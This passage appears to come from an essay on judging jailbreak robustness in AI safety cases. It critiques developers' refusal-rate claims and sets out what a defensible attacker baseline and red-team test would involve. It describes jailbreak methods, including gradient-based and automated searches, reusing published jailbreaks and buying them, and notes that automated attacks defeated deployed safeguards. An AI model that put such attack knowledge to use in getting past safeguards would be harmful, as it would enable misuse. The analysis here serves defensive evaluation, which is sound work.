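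*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The released system also has classifiers, which should stop some of the requests that the model does not refuse.

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. A safety case would need a different attack baseline for each, because someone misusing Fable has to get past its safeguards, while someone seeking Mythos has to get through the application process or take over an approved account.

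Anthropic's system card for the earlier Fable 5 says that internal and external red teams attacked its cyber safeguards. When the safeguards' classifiers detect cyber use, a less capable model answers instead. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after one jailbreak led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That rate covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to find another.

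In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This describes the result of a search, so its weight depends on how hard the testers looked and which attacks they used. For prompt injection, the contents of another Anthropic system card list external red-teaming, tests against adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which cover a much wider range of attackers than a stored set of attacks does.

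Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from early 2026, reports changes in automated safety scores relative to an earlier model, separately from human evaluation and red-teaming. Relative scores can show progress but can't establish that the risk is below a threshold. Google DeepMind has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October 2026 on the company's *Model cards* page. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes tests with AgentDojo and an internal set of single-turn jailbreak templates, and reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests even under attack. But the templates are a static attack set, and single-turn tests leave out attackers who respond to a refusal. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model for red-teaming.

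Clymer and colleagues' method needs an estimate of the effort a successful attack takes, and none of these figures provides one. Most are rates on attacks the developer already had.

### Realistic attackers and unlimited ones

A developer could object to a worst-case standard. An attacker with the model's parameters, unlimited computing time and expert help might break almost any current chat model, but few people who want to misuse a commercial model have any of these. GCG and REINFORCE need the parameters, so a novice with $30,000 and a few months can't run them on a closed model. The novice also risks a ban with every failed prompt. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden developers for no benefit.

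This objection is right about who belongs in the baseline. Using that baseline also makes testing feasible, since a red team may be able to outperform the attackers it represents. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match nation states. A safety case can therefore rely on red-teaming for novices in a way it can't for intelligence agencies.

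But attackers with little skill can use other people's discoveries. If an expert spends 1,000 hours on a jailbreak that works for any request and then posts it online, the next person needs only a few minutes. The relevant measure for a novice is the time and money needed to obtain an attack, which may be far less than what is needed to invent one. This is why Clymer and colleagues let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks, and why their developer keeps testing after release.

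Automation can also reduce the skill an attacker needs. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that an automated attack had beaten deployed safeguards that had survived thousands of hours of human red-teaming. The number of hours safeguards survive against human red-teamers is therefore weak evidence of how much effort an attacker with good software would need.

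A test also isn't necessarily conservative just because the tester has more access than a real attacker. On R2D2, GCG could use the model's gradients but did far worse than TAP, which needs only the model's text. A developer who ran only GCG and described white-box access as a safety margin would have underestimated what attackers without that access could do. Extra access adds a margin only if the tester also runs the attacks available to people without it.

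For some systems, a realistic attacker has almost no limits. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its parameters and can attack it for as long as they like without being banned. They can also fine-tune it not to refuse, so resistance to prompts would be a poor measure of its safety. Clymer and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their safety case, and they say the case is hard to make where a few answers could cause great harm or harm could follow within days. In those situations, delaying an attacker gives little protection, so the developer needs something much closer to a claim that no successful attack exists.

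### What a defensible baseline would specify

A developer with a defensible baseline might write something like this, with invented figures:

*Twenty paid testers, each with 200 hours, $30,000 and a description of the safeguards, tried to get useful answers to 60 requests from the system as released. They could use any attack, including published jailbreaks and automated searches that reward any harmful response. The fastest tester needed 150 hours to fulfil ten requests. We assume that novices will not obtain a faster method, and we will withdraw this claim if one appears.*

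A reader can challenge each part of this statement. For example, they could argue that real attackers have more money, or that the 60 requests leave out an easier route to harm. The statement includes the fastest tester's time because an average alone would hide the one person whose method others might copy. It also includes the assumption that the testing can't establish.

For jailbreaks, the attacks should include at least one search with an adaptive target, at least one search that rewrites the whole request, and attempts by people who know how the defence works. A fixed-target search can still be included, because it takes little compute and on some models a well-chosen prefix does nearly as well as REINFORCE. But it should not be the only basis for the effort estimate, and multiplying its result by a standard safety factor would not fix the problem. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the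 default prefix gave Llama-2 and Llama-3 almost the same score but understated success much more on Llama-3. A factor large enough for Llama-3 would be excessive for Llama-2, and nobody could have told from the default scores which factor each model needed.

The developer could check how well the red team finds weaknesses by giving it a version of the system with weaknesses planted in it. If the team finds only two of ten, its failure to break the real system is weak evidence that the system is safe. Finding all ten would make that failure stronger evidence, though planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

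The baseline also needs conditions for re-testing, such as a change to the model or its classifiers, a newly published attack, or possibly a fall in the price of jailbreaks. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer offers a bounty for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A falling price would be a sign that attacks are getting cheaper, even if the developer's own searches still fail. A high price with no sellers is harder to interpret, because people who have found a working jailbreak may prefer to keep it.
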